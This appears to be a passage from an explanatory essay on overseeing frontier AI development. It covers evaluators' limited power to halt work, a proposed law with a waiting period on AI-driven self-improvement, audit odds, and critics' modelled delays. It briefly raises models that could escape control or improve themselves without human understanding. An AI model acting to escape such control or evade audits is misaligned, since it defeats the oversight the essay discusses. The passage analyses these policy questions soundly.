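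METR now works at both companies, which makes them easier to compare. But a gap in METR's methods could cause it to miss the same kind of misbehaviour at both.

#### Publishing is not stopping

The evaluators' main power is to publish what they find. According to NPR, a METR report in November on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research led to calls for new regulation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's principles for assessors include a period to fix findings before they become public. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it is less reassuring when the finding concerns a model that thousands of people inside the company are already using.

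A dangerous training run might need to stop within hours. An evaluator could have the right to pause it for a short time, perhaps three days, while the board examines the evidence. A mistaken pause would waste a few days of computing time, and the company could limit the number of pauses per year to prevent abuse. Neither company has announced that it gives evaluators this power, so those who find something alarming still have to persuade the people who want to continue.

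### Should a government be able to refuse?

In November 2026, Amodei outlined a law that would let the government block public releases, training and internal use of AI systems if they posed "an unacceptable risk to the public". The government would have to follow a defined procedure, to avoid arbitrary or secret decisions. His five principles are compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators at every frontier company, a speed limit on the use of AI to improve AI, and control over the pace of development as a whole. He opposes a general pause because he thinks it is infeasible, expects great benefits from AI and does not want authoritarian states to build it first.

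The speed limit would require a company that had trained a significantly more capable model to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve later models. An agency could extend the wait. Amodei wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait voluntarily.

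Reviewers could do much more in 60 days than in 14. The two auditors in the proposed pilot of comprehension audits would conduct about two audits a week, so they could complete four in 14 days and 17 in 60. If 10% of the work on the new model would fail an audit, their chance of finding at least one failure would be 34% after 14 days and 83% after 60. To complete that many audits, they would already have to know the company well, because the pilot sets aside about two weeks for auditors to get to know it.

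Officials would have the same trouble understanding the model as everyone else, and would depend on the company for much of their information, as the FAA depended on Boeing. Under a law that lets the government block a model only when the risk is unacceptable, a model whose risk nobody can judge goes ahead. If the law instead requires the company to show that the risk is acceptable, that model stays on hold. American drug law places this burden on the developer, but a drug company can run a trial on a few dozen people, and there may be no equally safe trial for a model that could escape control.

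#### Too far, or not far enough

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape rules in their own favour, as Axios reported in December 2026 in *AI leaders beg*. This is a fair worry about any law that a leading company helps to design. Anthropic can easily afford risk assessments and resident evaluators, while a new competitor might not be able to. But a waiting period for unusually capable models would hold back the leading companies most, including Anthropic. The charge would be more convincing if the final law also placed heavy duties on companies whose models are far behind.

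The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks the plan does too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) supports the risk assessments, testing and evaluators. He thinks disputes over which models to block are unavoidable because no one can measure the risks well, but he would still rather the government decide than the companies.

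His main objection is that the plan would gain too little time. The group modelled a wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 and generously assumed that it applied to every improvement in a model. The table gives the median delays, which are very uncertain.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
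| Wait of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In the model, holding back one large training run for six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days. The delay is so short presumably because researchers can keep working with the previous AI systems.

Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower development, far longer than the United States' lead over China, so it probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one. If China refused and was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind.

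They also disagree about what a law should limit. Lifland prefers capping the computing power that companies may use for AI research over blocking a model until its safety has caught up with its abilities. An inspector could check a cap by counting chips and hours, and a waiting period by looking at a calendar, without judging whether anyone understands the model. But these simple rules delay a safe model for as long as a dangerous one.
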